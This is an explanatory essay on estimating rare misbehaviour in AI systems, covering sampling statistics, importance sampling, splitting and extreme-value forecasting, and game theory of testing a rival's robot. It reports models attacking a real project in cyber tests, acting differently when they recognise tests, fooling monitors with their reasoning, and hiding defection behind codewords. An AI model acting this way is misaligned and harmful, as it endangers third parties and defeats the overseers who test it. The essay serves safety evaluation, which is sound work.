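After 3,000 clean runs, Alice can be fairly relaxed about a single encounter. If the robot's defection rate is at the 0.1% limit, she has a one in a thousand chance of meeting a defection. But at that rate, a million encounters would include about 1,000 defections.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that safety tests usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. They define the aggregate risk as the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the unwanted behaviour, when each query gets one answer:

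1 − (1−*p*₁)(1−*p*₂)…(1−*p*_*n*)

Here *p*_*i* is the chance of the behaviour on query *i*. If every query has the same one-in-a-million chance, the aggregate risk over a million queries is 63%.

Alice doesn't know the robot's defection rate, so to predict future encounters she has to average over the rates it might have. The simplest assumption is a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the test. The chance that the next *m* encounters are all clean, given that *n* runs were, is then

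∫₀¹ (1−*p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫₀¹ (1−*p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n*+1) / (*n*+*m*+1)

The lower integral is the chance of *n* clean runs, averaged over all the rates, and the upper one is the chance that those runs and the next *m* encounters are all clean. For 3,000 clean runs the formula gives:

| Encounters to come | Chance that none ends in defection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% |
| 100 | 96.8% |
| 3,000 | 50% |
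| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

A test with no defections therefore gives only a 50% chance that an equally long period afterwards will also have none. For a 95% chance, the test must be about 19 times as long as the period it is supposed to cover. Covering a million encounters would take 19 million runs, which would cost about $380,000 at two cents each.

The last row depends heavily on the prior. Under a uniform prior, a robot that defects half the time is as likely as one that almost never does, which seems too pessimistic for robots built to cooperate. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and raises the chance of a clean million from 0.3% to about 5%. If Alice starts with an even chance that the robot *never* defects, and spreads the other half evenly over all the rates, the chance rises to 99.97%.

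Alice can't tell from 3,000 runs which of these is right, because a robot that defects once in 100,000 runs passes a test of that length 97% of the time. A rate of exactly zero also seems hard to justify for a sampled policy. The softmax gives every token some probability, so defection always has some chance of occurring unless a cutoff removes the tokens that lead to it. Alice would do better to plan for a few defections. How many she can tolerate, and whether the threat of testing keeps Bob honest, depends on payoffs as well as probabilities.

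### Many runs of a few prompts

The rule of three applies only if the runs are independent draws. Repeating the same seed adds no evidence if the computation repeats exactly, and neither does repeating a greedy run under the same server load. Such repeats are easy to avoid, but it is also easy to make the mistake of counting thousands of runs from a handful of prompts as independent evidence.

Suppose the robot always cooperates on 99% of the prompts it will receive and defects in 10% of runs on the rest. Its overall defection rate is 0.1%. Alice can do 3,000 runs and picks her prompts at random from those the robot will receive.

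| Different prompts | Runs per prompt | Chance that the robot passes with no defections |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7% |
| 100 | 30 | 38% |
| 10 | 300 | 90% |

With 3,000 prompts, the test achieves the bound given by the rule of three. With 10 prompts, there is a 90% chance that none of them is the kind that causes defection, and running each one a million times wouldn't change that.

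Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss. If each prompt gets *k* runs, then *n* runs carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*k*−1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if all prompts are equally risky and 1 if each prompt produces the same action every time. In this example ρ is about 0.1, so 3,000 runs spread across 10 prompts are worth about 98 independent runs. The rule of three then gives a limit of about 3%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 runs were independent. Alice can't estimate ρ from a test in which the robot never defected, so she has to guess it or use as many different prompts as she can.

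Real models do seem to vary in how likely they are to misbehave on different prompts. Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each prompt and found that many prompts had a small but nonzero chance of producing harmful output, often below 1%. The few prompts with the highest chances often accounted for much of the total risk. With a fixed number of runs, it is therefore usually better to test many prompts once each than a few prompts many times, though repeated runs are useful for examining a prompt that already looks suspicious.

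### Settings and circumstances

The tested robot needs the same weights, prompt, sampling settings, tools and safeguards as the real one. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI therefore does not claim to know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is not an estimate for a version with its safeguards on, because that is a different system.

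Smaller differences can matter just as much. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up the incident for AISI with experiments that had no connection to the real internet. For one experiment, they built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts like the ones agents write for themselves when a long task no longer fits in their context. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs.

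In another experiment, researchers restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code in the original incident, and edited its summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, it still attacked every time. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of those replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

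| Situation | Behaviour counted | Share of Mythos 5's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original challenge | Any unsanctioned action | 21% |
| 100 simulated challenges | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% |
| Replay from one point in the incident | Starting the attack on the project | 83% |
| Replay with 16 edits and an instruction not to attack | Continuing the attack | 12% |

These figures count somewhat different things, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, testers who had each tried only one of these situations would have formed very different views of the model. The binomial intervals don't cover this uncertainty from the choice of situation. For example, the interval for 3 attacks in 25 runs, 2.5% to 31%, applies only to that edited replay.

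Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models directly, at the same points in the task, whether attacking would harm real people. Mythos 5 often said yes, and then attacked when allowed to continue. Five other models showed the same mismatch between answer and action, though for some of them it depended on how the researchers worded the question. Asking Bob's robot whether it would defect is therefore a poor substitute for running it up to the decision.

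### Recognising a defection

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the robot's final word settles whether it defected, but in a long task someone has to judge. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, so dividing 19 by 122 would overstate the share of runs that went wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues track five stages of an attack, from looking into an outsider's project to delivering malicious code. All the models they tested frequently reached the first stage, but Anthropic's Opus 5 reached the last in only 1% of runs. The same transcripts could make that model look alarming or nearly safe, depending on which stage Alice counts as defection, so she and Bob should agree on that before the test.

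Thousands of runs are too many for people to read, so another model will usually judge them, and it will make mistakes. If it catches only a share *s* of defections, then *n* runs with no reported defection rule out rates above about 3/(*sn*). A judge that misses half of the defections therefore doubles the limit. If the judge also wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand, it will report about three defections in 3,000 runs of a robot that never defects, and Alice will think the robot's policy defects once in a thousand runs.

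The flagged runs are few enough for a person to check, as Kadadekar did in the study of refusals. Missed defections are harder to find because they are scattered among thousands of runs that look fine. Alice can measure how often the judge misses defections by testing it on runs that she knows contain them. If it catches all of 300 known cases, its miss rate is probably below 1%, again by the rule of three.

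This check works only if the known cases resemble the ones that the robot would produce. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on weak grounds, that its target was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident, in which its own monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour because the model's reasoning made the action look acceptable. A judge misled by such reasoning in one run may be misled in every run. In that case *s* is close to zero for defections of that kind, and extra runs won't reveal them.

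A search for defections can miss the runs that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This wider search covered many kinds of work besides cybersecurity tests, so dividing four by 481 million would give a poor estimate of how often these models break into real systems during such tests.

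### Situations missing from the test

Alice's prompts also have to be a representative sample of future encounters. Jones and colleagues assume in their method that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Nobody knows that distribution in advance for a robot that will negotiate with strangers for a year, and next year's offers may be very different from last year's.

The damage is easy to quantify. Let *w* be the share of real encounters with some feature that never appeared in the test, such as a transfer larger than any that Alice tried. The robot's real defection rate is then

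(1−*w*)·*p*_tested + *w*·*p*_untested

Clean runs limit *p*_tested, but *p*_untested could still be as high as 1, because no number of runs can bound defection that depends on something absent from all of them. If *w* is 1%, then 3,000 clean runs still allow up to about 11,000 defections in a million encounters, and three million clean runs only lower that limit to just over 10,000.

The missing feature could be a codeword that Bob has trained the robot to respond to, a date after the test, or the fact that the encounter is real. If the robot can tell simulations from real encounters, every real encounter has an untested feature, so *w* is 1 and the clean runs put no limit on the chance of defection.

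Neither Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 simulated challenges. If those challenges were a fair sample of the situations that matter, the rule of three would suggest that either model would do so in fewer than about 3% of such situations. But when the models held back, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might well attack where the obstacles are smaller, and a test that records only the final action can't detect this difference in reasoning.

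Test recognition complicates the result for Opus 5.5. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Recognising a simulation can also make a model behave worse than it would in a real situation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better when the targets are real.

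## Can defection too rare to appear in the samples be estimated?

Alice can sometimes estimate a defection rate that is far too low to show up in her runs of Bob's robot. She can make the robot defect more often and then correct the estimate for that change, or she can measure how likely it is to defect on many prompts and extrapolate to worse prompts than any she tried. In favourable cases these methods need a thousand times fewer runs than counting defections does. But most of them require access to the robot's internals, and they can miss defections that arise differently from the ones they are designed to detect.

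### Importance sampling

Suppose the robot answers with a single token and defects with probability 0.0001. A thousand ordinary runs would contain no defection about 90% of the time. Alice therefore runs a version changed to defect 10% of the time, for example by raising the temperature to about 4.2. Defection is now 1,000 times as common as in the original robot, so she counts each defection as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001 of a defection.

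In 1,000 runs she expects about 100 defections, which together count as 0.1 of a defection. Dividing that by the 1,000 runs gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The number of defections has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5, so the typical error is about 9.5% of the true rate. Direct sampling would need about 1.1 million runs to be as accurate.

This technique is called importance sampling. The one-token example is circular, because Alice has to know the rate of 0.0001 to work out the weight. With longer outputs she can calculate the probability of any particular text, but she doesn't know which texts end in defection. The changed robot finds some of them for her, and she estimates the rate as

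(1/*n*) Σ_*i* *h*(x_*i*) · *p*(x_*i*)/*q*(x_*i*)

Here *h* is 1 if text x_*i* ends in defection and 0 otherwise, *p* is the text's probability under the real robot, and *q* is its probability under the changed one. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the changed robot can produce every defecting text that the real one can.

### Why long outputs make the weights unstable

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight *p*/*q* is a product with one factor per token. Small differences in these factors multiply into huge differences in weight between texts.

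Suppose the change also affects the robot's wording. At each step, the real robot chooses between two equally good words with equal probability, while the changed one picks the first 60% of the time. Each choice of the first word multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, and each choice of the second multiplies it by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. These choices add noise to the estimate even though they are unrelated to defection.

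| Words affected by the change | Typical error after 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 77% |
| 200 | 590% |

A thousand runs of direct sampling have a typical error of about 320%, so importance sampling becomes the less accurate method beyond about 170 affected words. It also tends to underestimate the chance of defection, which is the more dangerous error. With 200 affected words, the typical weight is only about 2% of the average, so most sets of runs give an estimate that is much too low, and an occasional set gives one that is much too high.

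In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to limit how much the weights vary for answers to a single fixed prompt. They steer a model to make it less safe. To do this, they record its internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model writes. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, and from then on every factor in the weight is 1. In the example above, switching back after 50 words would reduce the error to 28% if the robot still defected 10% of the time.

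They first showed how much a small sample can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and drew 10,000 answers per request from each model at *T* = 1. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled answers was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Sampling gave each model many more chances to fail than greedy decoding did, but these figures were measured, unlike the jailbreak figures from Joshi and colleagues.

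With importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. They report estimating probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples. With direct sampling, 500 samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time. Importance sampling also did at least as well as direct sampling in tests of flattery and made-up facts, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

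The evidence is weaker for very rare behaviour. The researchers checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples and left out requests for which those samples contained no harmful answer. One of their estimates is five in a trillion, which is too small to check by direct sampling. They also tested only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. A robot that reasons and negotiates for thousands of tokens would make the weights much less reliable.

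An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the risk on another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for the worst rewording.

### Rare prompts instead of rare answers

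Wu and Hilton (2024) began research on this problem in language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and called it low probability estimation. They tried to estimate how often a random prompt would make a model choose a particular token. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the prompt.

The researchers tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. They measured the true probabilities of the target tokens, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 prompts.

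Two of the methods use importance sampling. ITGIS samples a token more often if it tends to raise the target token's logit, but it treats each position separately, so it can miss cases where two tokens matter only in combination. MHIS takes a random walk through whole prompts, replacing one token at a time and favouring replacements that raise the target's logit.

The other two extrapolate from the model's internal values and don't require a prompt that produces the target. GLD fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would fall to zero. QLD splits the internal values from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent and contribute about equally to the outcome.

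Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss *r* − ln *r* − 1, where *r* is the true probability divided by the estimated one. A perfect estimate scores zero. The table shows the average loss over all eight kinds of prompt.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
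| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for direct sampling, which would almost never find the target. Importance sampling did best at every size, but its estimates were still rough. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 3.8 times too low or 11 times too high.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that use a model's internal values, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but anyone who understands the hash function can estimate how often that hash would occur. Similarly, if a robot defects only when it sees a secret password, Alice will not find the password by searching, but she may still be able to tell from the robot's internals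 that one exists.

They suggest a similar use for a model that behaves well only when it believes it is in training. A tester could draw prompts from a distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action. Most of those prompts would never arise in real use, so the estimate would not give the rate in real encounters. Alice could still learn from it that the robot is capable of such an action.

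### Reaching a rare event in stages

Adaptive multilevel splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately unlikely ones. It works as follows:

1. Run 2,000 simulations and score each by how close it came to defection.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% reach.
3. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the top 10%.
4. Change each copy at random, but undo any change that takes it below the threshold.
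5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches defection itself, then multiply together the shares that survived each stage.

If 10% survive each of four stages, the estimated rate is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. In the ideal case, where the changed copies are as good as fresh independent draws, the typical error is about 13%. Direct sampling would need about 560,000 runs to match that accuracy.

Step 4 is awkward with text, because changing one word can completely alter a prompt's meaning. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) therefore apply the method to the model's internal values just before it computes the logits, because they can change those values by tiny amounts. Each set of these values is a state, and its score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero. They keep the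 top 40% of 2,000 states at each stage, so estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion token takes about 23 stages. Between stages they make 900 small random moves, guided by a probability distribution fitted to the model's ordinary internal values.

They tested this on the same small models and the same eight kinds of prompt, with ITGIS, MHIS and QLD as baselines. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates more heavily, QLD did better than splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. Across the methods, the spread of errors from token to token ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000 (about 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten).

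Parulekar and Liu also criticise the earlier evaluation. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is infinite for an estimate of zero, and the two importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Someone testing a real system wouldn't have those probabilities, because the test is meant to estimate them. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates. They also fixed a bug in the code for QLD, which improved its results. Importance sampling's lead in the table above is therefore less secure than it looks.

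The new results also have problems. Even 4.3 billion prompts produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times, so the "true" probability of such a token has a standard error of almost 50%. The method may also count internal states that no actual prompt could produce. Parulekar and Liu say that it does not certify safety, and nobody has shown that it works on large models or on behaviour longer than one token.

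Splitting can also work on whole texts. Suppose Bob's robot becomes suspicious of its partner in one negotiation in 100, and one in 100 of those ends in defection. Alice can wait for the robot to become suspicious, continue that negotiation 100 times, and count each ending as a hundredth of a run. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method regularly shifts sampling towards partial texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. All the text comes from the original model, so they need no steered version. They report better efficiency and reliability than direct sampling on both small and large models.

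In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) instead keep the prompt fixed and edit the answer step by step, accepting or rejecting each edit. According to Angell and colleagues, Dorman's team tested this method on the readability of a small model's stories, so their results are less direct evidence about defection.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

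Alice also has to allow for prompts she has never tried. Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use these measurements to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of prompts.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

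−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

and choose the constants *C* and *k* to fit the ten highest values in the test. The formula means that −log *Q* shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose Alice's 1,000 prompts give the first two rows of this table. The number of zeros falls by a third between them, from six to four, and the formula continues that pattern:

| One prompt in | Has a defection rate above |
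|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.002 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.017 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 (forecast) |

The first test of the method used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. It used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to make forecasts for sets of up to 90,000, 900 times the size of the smallest sample. In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, resisting shutdown and copying itself to another computer. It did so under 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant.

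The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets. The baseline assumes that the logarithms of the elicitation probabilities follow a log-normal distribution.

| Forecast | Extreme value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 (50) | 2.4 (250) |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 (6) | 3.7 (5,000) |
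| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 (20) | 2.5 (320) |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 0.06 (1.1) | 0.12 (1.3) |
| The same, if no test prompt exceeded 0.5 | 0.19 (1.5) | 0.28 (1.9) |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above 0.5 | 1.05 (11) | 4.10 (13,000) |

The figures for misaligned actions combine power-seeking with the other two kinds. In absolute terms, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, or by 0.14 in cases where no test prompt had exceeded 0.5. These errors are less impressive than they look, because if a test prompt already has a probability above 0.5, the highest probability in a larger set can't be more than twice as high. The misuse forecasts are closer to Alice's problem. They were off by a factor of 50 on average, and an error that large could mean 1,000 defections where 20 were forecast.

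The misuse forecasts of the highest probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Overestimates are the better error for Alice, since she would rather prepare for defections that never happen than be caught unprepared.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per prompt and checked each for a keyword. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, but that few samples can't measure rates as low as the 0.000001 in Alice's first row. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate such low rates for each prompt. Using 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted how likely the rest were to include a prompt above a given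 level of risk.

### What a rival would have to reveal

The methods differ greatly in how much of the robot Alice needs to see.

| Method | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Counting defections | Text |
| Forecasting from repeated samples, as in Jones and colleagues | Text |
| Continuing promising partial texts, as in Liu and colleagues | Text, and the ability to restart from any point |
| Forecasting from the probability of a fixed output | Token probabilities |
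| Importance sampling by changing the temperature or prompt | Token probabilities |
| Steering, as in Angell and colleagues | Weights |
| The methods of Wu and Hilton and of Parulekar and Liu | Weights |

Bob could plausibly grant text access, since companies already sell it. Letting Alice restart the robot from any point is a bigger request because she could write part of the robot's output herself, but it doesn't expose the weights. Token probabilities reveal more about a model than text does and could help a rival imitate it, so Bob may well refuse to share them.

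If Bob supplies token probabilities, Alice also has to trust them. She can check those of common tokens by counting how often the tokens appear. But if he claims that defection has a probability of one in a million, she would need millions of runs to check by counting, which is what she was trying to avoid.

Alice probably can't use the best-tested method for whole answers herself, because Bob is very unlikely to hand over his weights, especially to someone who plans to build a version of his robot that defects on purpose. An auditor or neutral host could apply the method instead and tell Alice only the estimated rate.

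### Defection with a different cause

Extrapolation works best when rare defections are extreme cases of behavior that appears in milder form during the test. For example, if a robot becomes slightly more likely to defect as an offer becomes less fair, its responses to fair offers give some evidence of how it would respond to unfair ones.

Now suppose that the robot in the forecasting example also defects whenever a prompt contains a certain codeword, which appears in one prompt in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that none of Alice's 1,000 test prompts contains the codeword, in which case the defection rates on those prompts will still follow a smooth curve. From that curve she would expect about one defection in a million encounters, but there would be about 11, because the codeword would cause about ten more. If Bob used the codeword in every encounter with Alice, the robot would defect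 every time.

The other methods have trouble with the codeword too. Steering may make the robot defect more often for ordinary reasons, such as greed or suspicion, but if none of Alice's prompts contains the codeword, the weighted estimate covers only defection for those reasons. Splitting needs a score that rises gradually as the robot gets closer to defecting, but a prompt with half of the codeword may score no higher than one with none of it.

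Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate their forecasts are when real prompts differ in kind from the test prompts. If the robot behaves differently when it recognises a simulation, the whole curve describes only its behaviour in simulations, even when extended to a billion prompts.

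## How much defection can cooperation tolerate, and how many samples deter it?

Alice can profit from trusting Bob's robot even if it sometimes defects, but this gives Bob a reason to make it defect as often as she will tolerate. Alice can remove that incentive with a few test runs if she commits to refusing any robot that defects in one of them. In a standard example, four runs are enough, although they reveal very little about the robot's defection rate. The threat of refusal doesn't prevent accidental defections, which become more common when robots copy simulations of each other.

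### The trust game

Kovařík and colleagues study this temptation in a trust game. Bob's robot asks Alice to lend it $100,000, which it can use to make a $40,000 profit. Alice can trust the robot or walk out. If she trusts it, the robot can cooperate by splitting the profit equally or defect by keeping her money. The payoffs are in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
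|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does best to send a robot that defects, so Alice walks out and both get nothing.

If the robot defects with probability *q*, a loan has these average payoffs:

Alice: 20(1−*q*) − 100*q* = 20 − 120*q*

Bob: 20(1−*q*) + 100*q* = 20 + 80*q*

Alice makes a profit on average as long as *q* is below 1/6, or about 16.7%. A policy that defects once in a thousand runs costs her $120 per loan on average compared with one that never defects. With one defection in ten, she would still gain an average of $8,000 per loan. But Bob's average payoff rises by $800 with each percentage point of defection, so he wants to defect as often as she will tolerate.

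### When Alice learns only the probabilities

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 for mixed-strategy simulation to learn exactly how often the robot defects. Kovařík and colleagues show that this doesn't help, even though she can now refuse any robot that defects too often.

Bob could replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. Alice would see the 1% risk and trust the robot anyway. He could keep lowering the cooperation rate to 85%, where her expected profit of $2,000 just covers the cost of simulating.

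Bob can make the robot defect even more often, because Alice has already spent the $2,000 by the time she decides. From then on she will trust any robot that doesn't lose her money on average, so he chooses a cooperation rate of 100/120, or 83.3%. This raises his average payoff from $20,000 to $33,300.

Alice now breaks even on the loan and loses the cost of simulating, so she would rather not simulate. But if she trusts the robot without simulating it, Bob sends one that always defects. The only equilibrium is again for Alice to walk out.

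Cooperation still fails if Bob chooses at random between several robots. He would use the 83.3% version in place of every robot that Alice is willing to trust, and she would gain nothing from trusting it. This assumes that Alice trusts a robot when she exactly breaks even. If she didn't, Bob could make the robot cooperate very slightly more often, and her tiny profit still wouldn't cover the $2,000.

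Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version, with a technical restriction on how the robot may respond. If the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. The trust game is such a game because the robot chooses after it receives the money. Such a robot can treat Alice badly after every move except one, and make that one just good enough for her to choose. She then gets no more than she could have guaranteed herself, so simulation isn't worth paying for.

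### When Alice learns the action

With pure-strategy simulation, a high average rate of cooperation doesn't hide Bob's defections. If his robot cooperates 99% of the time, Alice trusts it on those occasions and walks out on the other 1%, so Bob gains nothing by defecting.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses a similar game. An AI assistant can earn $25,000 each for Alice and its maker, or steal $150,000, of which $100,000 is Alice's savings. Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and learn which it will do. In the cooperative equilibrium, the assistant defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and trusts it without simulating it the rest of the time. Some defection has to remain, because Alice would stop paying for simulations if the assistant never defected.

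The same reasoning applies to the loan. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever it reveals a defection, so it is worth $2,000 on average if the robot defects 2% of the time. Bob is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if Alice trusts the robot without simulating it one time in five, because a defecting robot then earns 100/5 = 20 on average, the same as if it cooperated. In a million encounters, the robot would try to defect about 20,000 times and succeed about 4,000 times.

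If the cost of simulating fell to $1,000, Bob's robot would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would still simulate four times out of five, because that frequency depends only on Bob's payoffs. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* proves that this pattern holds in general, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium changes abruptly.

The paper also proves that pure-strategy simulation that uses few resources makes both players better off in almost every "generalised trust game". These are games in which both players would gain if Bob could credibly commit to an action in advance.

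### Partial trust

Mixed-strategy simulation can still help if Alice has an option between full trust and walking out. Kovařík and colleagues suggest she could register her business where taxes are higher but banks are safer. She and Bob then get 10 each if the robot cooperates, and she loses only 25 to him if it defects. The robot can't tell which kind of trust she has chosen.

Partial trust gives Alice 10 − 35*q* on average. She prefers full trust as long as

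20 − 120*q* ≥ 10 − 35*q*

which means that *q* can be at most 10/85. Bob therefore stops at a cooperation rate of 75/85, or 88.2%. (The paper prints 88.3%, with a formula that doesn't give that figure.) If his robot defected any more often, Alice would switch to partial trust after simulating, and his average payoff would fall from about $29,400 to $11,800.

Alice now gains about $5,900 from trusting the robot, which is more than the $2,000 cost of simulation. She is still tempted to save that money by choosing partial trust without simulating. In equilibrium, Bob therefore usually sends the 88.2% robot but sends one that always defects 8% of the time, and Alice simulates 31% of the time.

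| Situation | Alice's average payoff | Bob's average payoff | How often Bob's robot is set to defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 0 | 0 | Often enough that Alice walks out |
| Mixed-strategy simulation | 0 | 0 | Often enough that Alice walks out |
| Mixed-strategy simulation with partial trust | 3.4 | 17.2 | 19% |
| Pure-strategy simulation | 17.6 | 20 | 2% |

Partial trust restores some cooperation, but Alice gets only about a fifth of what she would get by learning the robot's actual action. Kovařík and colleagues prove that partial trust helps in a broad class of games, on two main conditions. Some lower level of trust must offer Alice a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust does, and Bob must gain enough from full trust to make keeping him honest worthwhile.

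They also find that mixed-strategy simulation can help when the players prefer different projects and must agree on one before trust becomes an issue. In some games it works better than pure-strategy simulation. For example, Bob may need to protect his share of the profits with a random password. He would refuse to deal with Alice if she could learn the password through pure-strategy simulation, but with mixed-strategy simulation she would learn only that he picks one at random. They prove that deciding whether simulation helps in a given game is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method can do it quickly for every large game, so there is probably no simple test.

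### When Alice sees a limited number of runs

With a real language model, Alice usually has only a limited number of independent rollouts, rather than either kind of simulation. Kovařík and colleagues leave this case to future work.

*Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a closely related problem. One player commits to a randomised strategy, and the other sees a limited number of samples from it and treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. In most games that aren't zero-sum, if the ideal strategy under perfect observation is a random one, even slight uncertainty makes it a poor choice. Its probabilities are exactly those at which the other player would change their response, so an unlucky sample can make them switch. The committing player should shift the probabilities slightly in the direction that makes the preferred response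 more secure.

Suppose Alice runs Bob's robot 100 times and trusts it if it defects in at most 16 runs. The robot with an 83.3% chance of cooperating would pass only about half the time. Bob's best choice is to reduce its defection rate to about 11%, so that it passes about 95% of the time. Alice then earns about $7,000 on each loan before the cost of the runs, whereas she earned nothing when she knew the defection rate exactly.

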